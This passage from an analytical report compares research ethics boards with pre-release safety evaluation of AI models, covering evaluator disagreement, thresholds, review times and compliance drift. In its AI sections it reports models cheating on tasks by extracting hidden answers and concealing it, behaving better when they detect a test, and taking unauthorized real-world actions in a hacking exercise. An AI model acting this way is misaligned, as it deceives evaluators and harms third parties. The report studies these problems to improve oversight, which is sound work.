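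When boards disagree, even on principle, an applicant rejected by one may be approved by another. Gale and colleagues suggest that researchers who still get an unfavorable opinion after defending their design should resubmit to another committee with a detailed justification, which HRA guidance allows. This would almost always have worked for the neonatal trial, because the chance of drawing two of the three opposed committees in a row is under 5%.

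The same arithmetic helps applicants with bad studies. If one committee in four would approve a dangerous study, an applicant who tries three committees has a 58% chance that at least one approves it, unless the later committees learn of the earlier rejections and take them seriously. An AI developer has the same advantage if it can choose among evaluators who disagree, and the most lenient evaluators then end up setting the standard.

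### What might bring boards closer

Very few of the many proposed remedies have been tested. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) found 198 studies of ethics review published between 1979 and 2014. None was a controlled trial of a review procedure, randomized or not, and only two were longitudinal.

Researchers could test whether a reform makes ethics committees agree more by comparing committees that adopt it with committees that don't. *Can an ethics officer role reduce delays in research ethics approval?* used this design to study delay. It compared six British committees that got an ethics officer with 18 that didn't, before and after the change. The share of favorable opinions stayed at 33% in the committees with an officer and fell from 29% to 26% in the others, but the study doesn't show whether committees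 came to agree more.

The HRA already tries to reduce inconsistency by sending the results of its shared exercises to the committees that took part and using them to plan training. Trace and Kolstoe suggest that a committee far out of line with the others may need training or mentoring. This is sensible if the committee misread a rule, but it would be a mistake if the committee was the only one to notice a problem. Neither exercise compared committees that had received feedback with committees that hadn't, so the effect of feedback is unknown.

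Standard forms haven't been enough to make reviews consistent. The HRA gives its committees a template for minutes, based on ten areas that every review should cover. Committees reviewing the sleep box study used the template but still raised widely different themes, and they often recorded their concerns under the wrong heading.

Guidance on one disputed point looks more promising. A rule on when opt-out consent is acceptable would have left the 12 committees much less to disagree about. Gale and colleagues asked for such guidance, although they thought working out the limits case by case might be better than a rigid rule from above. To test whether guidance helps, someone would have to send out identical applications again after it appeared. In the survey *Ethics review of multi-centre trials in India*, 86% of researchers and 89% of committee members said new guidelines could improve decisions,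 but this shows only what they expect. Guidance also can't settle questions nobody foresaw, and new kinds of research raise many of them.

Boards could also write down their precedents and share them. Sunnybrook Health Sciences Centre, a hospital in Toronto, built a "decision bank" of its board's past rulings, sorted by issues such as consent, study design and privacy. Bean, Henry and colleagues (2010) describe how they set it up in *Enhancing Research Ethics Decision-Making*, but it was too early to measure any effect on consistency. The University of Otago in New Zealand houses a public archive. *Steps toward a System of IRB Precedent* reports a pilot of ways to summarize decisions for later use.

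Stark thinks such collections would help most boards, for different reasons. A board whose members rarely change comes to look for a narrow range of problems, and reading other boards' decisions could widen that range. A board with high turnover forgets its past decisions and could look them up. But researchers don't like to share current protocols because they fear losing their intellectual property, and AI developers would probably object at least as strongly. A shared archive could also spread one board's mistake to the others, which would make their decisions more consistent without improving them.

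Another possibility is to combine several independent judgments instead of having one group reach a consensus. None of these studies tried this with ethics boards, but we can estimate the effect. Suppose a quarter of all committees would reject a certain study. Two single committees would then reach different verdicts about 38% of the time. If panels of three committees decided by majority vote, without conferring, two panels would differ about 26% of the time. With panels of five, this falls to about 19%. This would require three or five times as much reviewing.

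A majority vote can also make review worse at catching danger. Suppose the quarter of committees that would reject a study have spotted a real hazard that the rest missed. A single committee stops the study 25% of the time, but a majority of three stops it only 16% of the time, since at least two of the three have to spot the hazard. If one objection out of three is enough, the chance rises to 58%. The same rule would have blocked the neonatal trial about 60% of the time, so a lone objection should probably lead to a closer look rather than automatic rejection.

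## Do evaluators of the same AI model reach the same conclusion?

Ethics boards that disagree about a study have read the same protocol, but AI evaluators produce much of their own evidence by running tests, so two teams can have different evidence before either makes a judgment. The model may behave differently in two runs of the same test, or one team may try harder to draw out an ability, for instance by giving the model better tools. Graders may also score the same output differently, and teams with identical scores may apply different thresholds for what counts as dangerous.

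### Random variation and test settings

The closest AI equivalent to sending one application to many committees is a series of joint tests by government institutes. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third, in which eight countries and the European Commission took part. The institutes mainly wanted to improve their methods. They tested models from 2025 or earlier, since the European Commission reported on the exercise in July 2025 (*AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*).

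For the cybersecurity part, Britain, Australia and the European Union's AI Office ran two open models, Model E and Model F, on two sets of hacking puzzles. All three started with the same settings, including ten attempts at each puzzle, and then each varied different ones. Because they divided the work this way, the exercise is better evidence of how settings affect results than of whether different institutes reach the same conclusions.

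Chance alone made a large difference to the results. In the easier set of 79 puzzles, Model E solved 39 of the puzzles on some attempts but not on others, and Model F had mixed results on 45. Two evaluators who each tried such a puzzle once could easily report opposite results without either making a mistake. Repeating the test reduced the uncertainty in the success rate over the first five attempts, but further attempts made little difference.

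Evaluators also have to decide what to count. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a puzzle each time it tries. One evaluator reports a 30% success rate. Another counts the puzzle as solved if any of ten attempts works, which happens 97% of the time. The 97% figure is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying, and the 30% figure to a customer who relies on a single answer.

Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's full ability. In the joint exercise, extra elicitation made surprisingly little difference. Doubling the amount of text a model could process on each attempt hardly helped. When the testers took away one tool for running code, the models usually did the same thing with another. But both models were weak, solving only about one in ten of the harder puzzles. A stronger model might make much better use of a higher text limit, so these results are a poor reason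 to do less elicitation now.

Analysts within the exercise even reached different conclusions about prompts. In one statistical analysis, changing the instructions to the model had no significant effect. A separate comparison of averages led to the conclusion that more structured instructions made the models worse. Model E's success rate on the easier puzzles fell from 67.5% to about 62%, and Model F's fell from 56.5% to as low as 50.8%. These drops may be real but too small to tell apart from chance.

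The tests contained mistakes too. One puzzle gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which made four out of ten attempts fail. A team that fixed the typo would have found the model more capable.

### Grading the same output

In another part of the exercise, Singapore tested in nine languages whether AI agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. Staff from the institutes then graded transcripts in languages they knew, and they sometimes disagreed about whether a transcript showed harm. Some also gave a firm pass or fail where others marked the case as impossible to assess. The graders had to settle questions such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymizing it.

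Two AI models also graded the transcripts and disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the grader and the language. The AI graders were usually more lenient, but for Mandarin Chinese both were stricter than the humans. They may have misread the Mandarin transcripts, or the people grading Mandarin may have been more forgiving than their colleagues. We can't tell which, because different people graded different languages. Disagreements over grading were one reason the Singaporean and Korean institutes, SG AISI and KR AISI (2026), ran a further joint test of how agents handle sensitive data in ordinary use.

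Grading can change a result even more when the model cheats. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

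| How METR treated attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tests can measure reliably |

So a single set of runs gave one evaluator results that differ by a factor of about 24. Each method has some justification. A model that steals the answer hasn't solved the task, but it has shown that it can get access to things it shouldn't. METR considered none of the three figures robust. Part of the problem is a shortage of long tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks in METR's collection take 16 hours or more.

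An evaluator also has to notice the cheating. A team that missed half of it would count those attempts as successes and get a longer time horizon from the same transcripts. The AI Security Institute treats its cheating figures as minimums because the automated monitor may miss some cases.

### What METR and OpenAI concluded about GPT-5.6 Sol

METR still reached a conclusion. It did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research or that it met the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published 13 days later, put Sol below "High", the level under Critical, for self-improvement. OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk.

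These conclusions are similar, but METR's is weaker. It would still be true if Sol were High but not Critical, and OpenAI's would not. METR also relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, not on its own time horizon measurements. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than two separate measurements would be.

METR concentrated on capabilities, but it also noted that Sol cheated and concealed misbehavior. METR found the discovery reassuring, because a company that catches such behavior would probably catch something worse. It would worry more about a future model with far fewer visible faults, because that model might have learned to hide them. Another evaluator could just as reasonably have seen the concealment as a reason to delay the release.

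Developers' descriptions of outside tests also need careful reading, because a test can be consistent with a developer's conclusion without having been designed to check it. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that METR's findings were "consistent with" its own assessment of how far the models speed up AI research. METR (2026) stated that its work on another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, was not meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies.

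### The same number on either side of a threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress, according to a Korean summary, *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (2026). In August 2026, the company's public report said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it gave a central estimate just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR read the private version and calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the main indicators.

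In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

More data didn't settle the question. METR later estimated the acceleration at a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations.

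With an estimate like this, the decision depends on the burden of proof. The model hasn't crossed the threshold if someone must show that the figure is above two, but it has if the threshold counts as crossed unless someone can rule that out. Two evaluators could agree on every number and still disagree about the decision, so a policy needs to state which rule applies.

The same dispute arose over Mythos 5.2. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its threshold for automated research, and Mowshowitz objected, citing METR's 1.9. He accepted Anthropic's decision that the model was below its second biology threshold, CB-2, but asked what result would have been high enough to cross it. In one exercise, graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Anthropic didn't state a cutoff, so outsiders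 can't check its decision.

Different companies' labels are also hard to compare because each company defines its own risk levels. OpenAI treats even Luna, the cheapest GPT-5.6 model, as High in biological and chemical risk, while Anthropic judged that its most capable model was below CB-2. These labels don't show that Luna is the more dangerous model, since there is no reason to assume that High and CB-2 mark the same level of risk.

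Anthropic and OpenAI may not be measuring the same thing when they assess a model's effect on AI research. A model that exactly doubled the pace of progress would reach Anthropic's early warning threshold. OpenAI would have to decide whether it was High, Critical or neither, and METR ruled out Critical for Sol without measuring any speedup inside OpenAI. A speedup also depends partly on the company. The same model might double the pace at a laboratory with plenty of computing power and do much less at one where researchers wait weeks for a free machine. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still uses the High and Critical levels for self-improvement, so this difference remains.

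### When the model suspects a test

Evaluators could all agree and still be wrong, because an AI model, unlike a protocol under ethics review, may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026) argues that this undermines the evidence from evaluations and becomes harder to detect as models get better at concealing what they know.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

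A model could wonder whether it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would. Anthropic tried to measure how often such awareness affects behavior in its audits by examining the model's internal activity. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Cheema complains that Anthropic offers almost no estimate of whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

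One small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put two models in a situation that tempts them to cheat, with and without an opening line identifying the situation as a test of behavior. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. Peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. But an evaluator who accepted cheating rates of up to 10% would pass Fable 5.2 if the test included the line and fail it otherwise.

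Agreement among evaluators doesn't help when a model behaves better in situations it classifies as tests. Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time in those situations and 20% of the time otherwise, and that it classifies 96% of tests correctly. Ten teams running similar tests will all measure a rate of about 1.8% and may take their agreement as confirmation. If the model never mistakes ordinary use for a test, it will misbehave there 20% of the time, about 11 times the measured rate.

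Nobody has published the figures needed for this calculation for Mythos 5.2. An approval based on such tests therefore shows that the model usually behaves well when it may have detected a test, which is less than the public would want to know. This problem affects tests of ability less. A model that breaks into a network has shown that it can, whether or not it detected the test, but a model that failed on purpose would look safer than it is.

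Bad behavior in a test is still informative. In July 2026, UK AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with access to the internet. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but for invalid reasons. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators take bad behavior seriously even when a model has described the situation as a simulation.

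According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models behaved better, but UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the reason is better training or greater awareness of tests. This matters to anyone approving the models, because an improvement from training should last after release, whereas one from awareness of tests may not.

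Reviewers could ask developers to run two versions of each important test, one with signs that it is a test and one without, and to report the difference in results. They could also make approval depend on monitoring after release. This would be only a partial safeguard, because Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of the properties monitoring relies on are weakening faster than they had expected.

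### How to compare approval decisions properly

No one appears to have published a large blinded comparison of AI approval decisions. So AI has no equivalent of the neonatal trial comparison.

To measure how often evaluators agree, researchers would have to give the same fixed version of a model to many evaluators and ask each whether to release it, release it with stated conditions, or hold it back. The evaluators should not know what the developer or the other evaluators concluded. Ideally, they also would not know which of their cases belonged to the study. This is much harder to arrange with a model than with a research protocol, because a model may give its own name when asked and only a few companies could have made a new frontier model.

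The researchers could also find out where the disagreement comes from. One team would repeat the same test many times to measure how much results vary by chance. Several teams would each test the model in their own way, and a single group would grade all the transcripts, to measure the effect of elicitation. All the teams would then grade one shared set of transcripts to measure differences in grading. Finally, each team would draw its own conclusion from one shared set of scores, which would show how far their thresholds differ. The cases should include borderline models, because easy cases make agreement look high. They should also include some models with flaws that the researchers planted, because evaluators can agree on the wrong answer.

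Having ten teams test the same live model would take 27,000 hours, based on the earlier rough guess of 2,700 hours per model. Asking reviewers to judge a shared set of existing results would take far less work. Researchers could take the test records of older models, remove the names, change enough details to prevent recognition, and send the files to several dozen reviewers. If 12 out of 48 reviewers voted to hold a model back, the share among all such reviewers would probably be between 15% and 39%. These reviewers would disagree only about how to judge the results, so evaluators who also ran and graded their own tests would probably disagree more.

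## How long does review take, and what does haste cost?

Every extra opinion on an AI model takes time, and developers want to release quickly. Researchers have complained about slow ethics boards for decades, so there are plenty of figures on how long boards take. There is much less evidence on what goes wrong when reviewers hurry, and the best of it comes from drug regulation and patent examination.

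### How long boards take

*Profile of Institutional Review Board Characteristics* (Berry, Khodyakov and colleagues, 2019), a study for the research organization RAND, examined review times at 263 American boards in government, hospitals and universities. According to GAO, when a study needed the full board, government boards took an average of about 25 days from submission to final approval, and university boards took about 44.

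RAND gave no average for independent boards, but two told GAO that they took about three weeks from submission to approval, while two boards attached to institutions said about 18 weeks. Four boards are too few to show how big the gap is, but the people GAO interviewed had plausible explanations for it. Independent boards often meet weekly or more often, and they can pay their members, while boards at universities and hospitals rely on volunteers with other jobs. University boards may try to improve a study's design as well as check that it is safe, and some have to wait for a scientific committee to finish first.

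British committees are fairly quick. In the first three months of 2026, their median review took 30 days for commercial studies and 27 for others, against a target of 60, according to the Health Research Authority's *Research Ethics Committee review* (2026). But a study needs more than a favorable ethics opinion before it can start in a British hospital. In England and Wales, the full approval, which adds a check on governance and legal compliance, took a median of 73 days for commercial studies and 70 for others in 2025, according to the Health Research Authority's *Research applications in the UK reviewed faster than ever in 2025* (2026).

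Review times vary widely around these averages, even for the same study. In *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol*, the approval needed to start an observational study of brain injury took a median of 114 days, ranging from one day in Serbia and Romania to 535 days in the UK. *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* describes two protocols that went to 34 boards. Some boards voted on the day they received the protocol, and one took 130 days. None of them objected to either study, so a long review is weak evidence that a board was more worried.

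Some of the spread in review times comes from how boards measure them. Rosenfeld (2020), in *Institutional Review Board Assessment*, points out that boards have no agreed start or end point. One board starts counting when the application arrives, and another only when its staff judge the application complete. Boards also don't adjust for difficulty, the way hospitals adjust their results for how sick their patients are, so a board that takes mostly routine studies will look efficient.

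### Where the time goes

For most of the 27 to 30 days, no committee member is looking at the application. The Health Research Authority's *Information for potential Research Ethics Committee Members* asks volunteers for four to five hours per meeting and another five to six hours of preparation. A meeting needs at least seven members and covers up to four studies, according to the Authority. With seven members and four studies, volunteers spend about 16 to 19 hours on each study in total, or between two and three hours per member.

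The rest of the time goes to waiting, work by staff and other offices, and changes by the applicants. Caligiuri, Allen and colleagues (2017), in *A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards*, tracked 807 clinical trials that won approval at five University of California campuses in 2014. They separately timed the administrative stage, before staff sent a trial to the committee, and the committee stage, from the first review to approval. For trials at several sites, the median was 24 days for the administrative stage and 33 for the committee stage, which includes any time the applicants spent answering the committee.

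Other offices caused much of the delay. At two of the campuses, half the trials needed three or more additional reviews, such as checks on biosafety or on who would pay for which treatment, and the median approval took 85 days. At the other three, only 15% of trials needed that many, and the median was 58 days. In Britain, *Research approvals iceberg* (Kolstoe and Carpenter, 2019) attributes most delays to hospitals' own research offices and describes the ethics committees as efficient. Kolstoe and Carpenter both chair ethics committees, so they have some interest in defending them, but the gap between 30 days for an ethics opinion and 70 for full approval is consistent with their account.

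Administrative review in California also took longer where each staff member handled more protocols, and less time where more of the staff had professional certification. The median total time fell from 103 days in the first quarter of the study to 62 in the third, which Caligiuri and colleagues credit to frequent feedback. Part of that drop is probably an artifact of the study's design, because it included only trials both submitted and approved in 2014. A trial submitted in January could take almost a year and still be included, but one submitted in September had to be approved in under four months.

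Applicants can be slow as well. In Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013), in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, investigators at 14 sites took 45 days on average to submit a study to their boards, which then needed only 14 days to approve it. (Most of those boards used expedited review.)

British committees don't count the time applicants spend on revisions as review time, and they usually ask for revisions. According to *Can an ethics officer role reduce delays in research ethics approval?*, 71% of applications to full committees received a provisional opinion in 2015. Committees went on to approve 99.9% of these. The trial that compared six committees with 18 others used ethics officers on the idea that, if nearly every problem can be fixed, fixing it before the meeting should save time.

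The officer read each application in advance, contacted the researchers and agreed on corrections with them. The officer could then tell the committee about these corrections, so that it could approve the study with conditions instead of asking to see it again. This made no clear difference. The average time to a final opinion fell from 33.3 to 32.0 days in committees with an officer and rose from 32.6 to 32.9 days in the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22). Committees with an officer gave provisional opinions 57% of the time, the same as before.

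One reason is that the officers often didn't do what the plan required. Of 100 applications with full records, 31 went to the committee before the officer and the researchers had spoken. The rules also kept researchers from changing an application until the committee had seen it. Committees raised 11 or 12 issues per application with or without an officer. One provisional opinion, for example, asked for an information sheet in "a less Americanised format".

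The trial also did not measure the applicants' own time, so it could not have detected faster revisions. But the committees asked for revisions about as often as before, so there is little reason to think that applicants spent less time.

### What happens when more cases arrive

A board with too many cases can let them wait or spend less time on each. Waiting gets worse much faster than most people expect. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, cases arrive at random, the board deals with them one at a time, and some happen to take longer than others. The average time from arrival to decision is then

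1 / (capacity − arrivals)

where capacity is the number of cases the board could decide in a week if it never ran out of work. For a board that can handle ten cases a week, the formula gives these figures.

| Arrivals per week | Average time to a decision | Average number of cases in hand |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Half a week | 4 |
| 9 | 1 week | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 weeks | 19 |

Raising arrivals from 9 to 9.5 a week adds less than 6% to the workload but doubles the delay, even though the board is still idle 5% of the time. Delays build up because several cases sometimes arrive together or one takes unusually long, and a board that is nearly always busy needs a long time to catch up. At 11 arrivals a week it never catches up, and after a year about 50 cases are waiting.

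By the same arithmetic, a little spare capacity can greatly reduce delay. If the board that receives 9.5 cases a week could decide 11 a week instead of ten, its average time per case would fall from two weeks to less than five days. A manager who cuts the number of reviewers after seeing them idle for an afternoon may therefore cause far more delay than the saving seems to justify.

Real boards don't fit the model exactly. British committees meet about ten times a year and have a fixed number of slots, so an application has to wait for a meeting even when there are few others. This may be why a lighter load has helped so little. Between 2018 and 2025, the number of final opinions fell by 24%, from 5,276 to 3,990, but the median time fell by only two or three days.

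Committees can review urgent applications ahead of others. Researchers at Oxford applied on June 24, 2026 to test a vaccine against a new variant of Ebola. A London committee reviewed the trial five days later and gave its final opinion on July 13, according to the Health Research Authority (2026). The process took 19 days, 14 of them after the first review. A fast track like this works as long as few applicants use it, because otherwise urgent applications have to wait for each other.

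Outsiders can't see when a committee keeps its queue short by spending less time on each case. Foy (2015), a statistician on a British committee, described meetings of "maybe 4 hours" that covered four to six studies. With six studies, each gets 40 minutes. If the number doubled and the meeting stayed the same length, each would get 20. Committees now allow about 30 minutes per study. Applicants usually spend five to 20 minutes of that answering questions, according to the Health Research Authority, so if the slot were halved to 15 minutes, it could end before the members had discussed the answers.

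In the ethics officer trial, committees that reviewed more than five studies per meeting took only two days longer than less busy ones (33.7 days against 31.7). They may have coped well, or they may have read and discussed each study less, which would have kept review times short but made the reviews worse. The trial did not time the discussions, so we can't tell which happened.

### What haste did to drug and patent decisions

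Researchers can't tell whether hurried decisions are worse without knowing how those decisions turned out, and ethics boards rarely collect that information. Caligiuri and colleagues did not try to define a good review, and they warn that a fast one may have been done badly. Drug regulators and patent offices leave better records, because a regulator may later withdraw a drug, and other patent offices may refuse the same invention.

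Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the FDA, which in return promises to act on most applications by a set date. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, found that approvals bunched in the last two months before the deadline. Drugs approved in those two months had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8). The interval is wide because regulators withdraw very few drugs.

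FDA staff replied that the data contained errors and that the conclusion did not hold once they were corrected. Carpenter and colleagues corrected their data and maintained that the main pattern remained. The result depends on so few drugs that a few errors could change it substantially, so the original figure of 5.5 deserves little weight.

Even with perfect data, the cause would be uncertain. Difficult applications take longer, so they are more likely to be undecided when the deadline approaches, and difficult drugs may cause more problems regardless of when they are approved. The bunching suggests that a deadline changes when reviewers decide, but it is weaker evidence that the deadline makes them decide wrongly.

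The patent evidence is stronger because it follows the same reviewers over time. The US patent office gives examiners less time per application after each of a series of promotions. Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman studied the effect of these promotions in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017). After a promotion, examiners searched less for earlier inventions, made fewer time-consuming objections, and granted more patents. The extra patents were of below-average quality.

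The study followed individual examiners, so the extra patents can't be explained by the office promoting lenient people. The extra patents were also worse than the rest, which they should not have been if promoted examiners granted more only because experience made them quicker to see that an application deserved a patent.

An examiner who wants to refuse a patent has to find the earlier invention and explain why it matters. Granting a patent takes much less work, so lack of time pushes examiners towards approval. AI evaluators similarly have to find a dangerous ability before they can object to it. If they run out of time, their report will look much the same as if the ability weren't there.

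This applies less well to ethics boards. A hurried committee can always send an application back with a few questions, which takes its members almost no effort, so haste might produce more needless revisions as well as more careless approvals. The size of the effect in patents doesn't carry over to ethics review or AI review. Judging an invention has little in common with testing a model for hacking ability, except that both require searching for a reason to say no.

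### Shorter tests for AI models

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers days to assess new models, down from months. Testers had six months with GPT-4, which came out in 2023. One of them told the newspaper that they found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only two months into the tests. OpenAI said it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them.

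OpenAI's answer is reasonable for automated tests, which can run side by side, so a company with enough computers can do in a week what once took months. Extra computers help less with work that depends on people, such as an expert trying one attack after another or a study of whether novices can complete a laboratory task with a model's help. A one-week test would probably have missed the abilities that took two months to find in GPT-4, unless the testers already knew what to look for.

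METR made a similar point that month about its evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model. It said it had done the evaluation in a relatively short time and with simple tools, and that more effort might have drawn out greater ability from the model.

It is hard to say whether the periods have shrunk further since then, because companies don't regularly publish how many days testers had with the final version of a model. Testers can also go without access for reasons unrelated to testing. Britain's AI Security Institute went without access to new models for 17 days in 2026, which would use up more than half of a 30-day review window.

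Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei worries that AI research could speed up faster than people can check the results. A review just before public release would be too late to prevent that, because companies may start using the model internally well before then.

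A wait of 60 to 90 days would let evaluators test a model with far fewer people. By the earlier rough estimate, Britain's institute needs 17 people to test a model in 30 days, but would need only nine in 60 days and six in 90. The wait would also be long by the industry's current standards. Anthropic's three Fable releases in 2026 came about 77 days apart on average, although a rule limited to much stronger models might not have covered all of them.

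However, a waiting period does not guarantee a thorough review. If the evaluators have no free staff, a model can sit in their queue for 80 of the 90 days and then get a hurried test, much as an ethics application can wait a month for less than three hours of each member's attention. A rule that sets a waiting period would also need to specify how much testing must happen during it.

### Fixed deadlines and clocks that stop

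Reviewers facing a deadline sometimes can't decide because information is missing. Until April 2026, British rules for drug trials paused the ethics committee's 60-day deadline whenever the committee asked for more information, and applicants could take as long as they liked to answer. A trial could wait half a year and still count as reviewed within the target.

New regulations ended this on April 28. The whole process now has a maximum of 107 days, according to the Health Research Authority's *The way we measure and report on Combined Review is changing* (2026). This allows seven days to check that the application is valid and then, as for other studies, 30 days for the first assessment, 60 for the applicant's answers and ten for the final decision. The HRA will keep reporting its performance on the 30-day and ten-day stages but not on the other two, so its figures still won't include applicants'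 full wait.

These limits are not absolute. Jones Day's *UK Clinical Trials Enter a New Regulatory Era* (2026) explains that the authorities must take "all reasonable steps" to meet them, and that the regulations allow some extensions. The FDA can also push back its goal date by three months after a major amendment to a drug application.

If the review clock stops while an applicant answers a question, reviewers don't have to decide on incomplete evidence. But they can also gain time by asking a question, and British committees often ask one. A fixed total time limit removes that temptation and makes the decision date predictable, but it can reward an applicant for answering late if the delay reduces the reviewers' time. The British rules avoid this by giving each side its own allowance, so the reviewers get their ten days whether the applicant takes one day or 60 to answer.

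AI evaluators need the same protection. Suppose a company gives testers a model on day one of a 30-day window, but a tool they need doesn't work until day 12. With a fixed release date, they have 18 days left. If the company then replaces the model with an improved version on day 25, they have five days with the version the public will use. A better rule would count only the days when testers had a working copy of the final version, and restart the count after any change large enough to make the earlier results doubtful. To keep testers from stretching the process, the rule could limit how often they may stop the clock and require them to name what is missing.

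It also matters whether a project can go ahead when the time for review runs out. A British drug trial can't start without a decision, so a late review delays the trial and gives the applicant reason to complain. Executive Order 14409 provides for voluntary access of up to 30 days, and a company can release its model even if the testers haven't finished. Slow reviewers are therefore easy to notice in the British system but can go unnoticed under the order, because they don't delay the release.

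## When does review shrink to filling in forms?

A reviewer who is short of time can check that an application is complete instead of judging whether the project is safe. Checking is quicker and leaves a record of work done. Checklist drift occurs when this kind of checking gradually replaces judgment about risk. It can happen without anyone being lazy or deciding that risk matters less. In American ethics boards, it happened while institutions were hiring better-qualified people and spending far more money on review.

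### How American boards became compliance offices

Until the late 1990s, volunteer professors ran most American boards, usually with one clerical assistant. They took ethics seriously but often paid little attention to the letter of the regulations, according to *Regulating Human Research*, a history by the sociologist Sarah Babb based partly on interviews with more than 50 people in and around the boards.

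Then a series of research scandals led federal regulators to crack down. Relias Media's *Common compliance problems* reports that regulators sent 269 letters to 155 institutions between October 1998 and June 2002. The letters contained 1,120 citations for noncompliance, about nine in ten of which concerned the ethics board. Only 13 institutions received no citations.

The regulators had no power to set ethical precedents, so their audits mostly covered procedure. They checked whether a properly constituted board had made each decision, considered the criteria in the regulations and followed its own policies. The institution had to prove all this with documents.

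Suppose one board debates a dose for 40 minutes and gets the researcher to halve it, but forgets to record that a member with a conflict of interest left the room. Another board approves the original dose in two minutes and keeps perfect records. An auditor who reads the files will find fault only with the first board.

Institutions reacted by reading the regulations as strictly as possible and hiring people to apply them. In a 2007 survey, more than half the respondents said their offices had at least three full-time staff. In another survey that year, the median cost of running a board at an academic medical center was about $780,000 a year. Professors rarely have time to master detailed rules, such as those on waiving one element of informed consent, but full-time staff do, so many decisions moved to the staff. At most research institutions, staff came to decide whether a study was exempt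 and what researchers should change before the board saw it. Professors still made up most of the board and discussed the most serious ethical questions.

Strict compliance slowed research so much that the offices came under pressure to become efficient, and they standardized their work. Babb writes that one result was goal displacement, in which people pursue the means (a complete file) instead of the end (a safe study). Such displacement is likely because it is easy to write a rule about how many members must attend a meeting, but no rule can settle in advance whether a risk is acceptable, since that depends on the study.

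Babb sees gains as well as losses in the change. Trained staff are good at applying complicated rules to large numbers of studies, and the volunteer system had become inadequate as medical research grew larger and more commercial. The history is strong evidence about who took over the work, but much weaker evidence about whether participants became less safe, because nobody had measured how well the old boards protected them.

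The paperwork also continued after the crackdown ended. According to GAO, HHS's oversight office carried out about seven inspections a year from 2010 to 2021, and more than 1,600 organizations had boards under its authority. At that rate, an average organization would be inspected about once every 230 years, compared with about once every eight years at the FDA's rate. Over the same period, the FDA restricted eight boards and the HHS office restricted none. But an institution could still get into serious trouble if it couldn't produce its documents, so it had good reason to keep paying the people who prepared them.

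### What boards discuss and what they leave out

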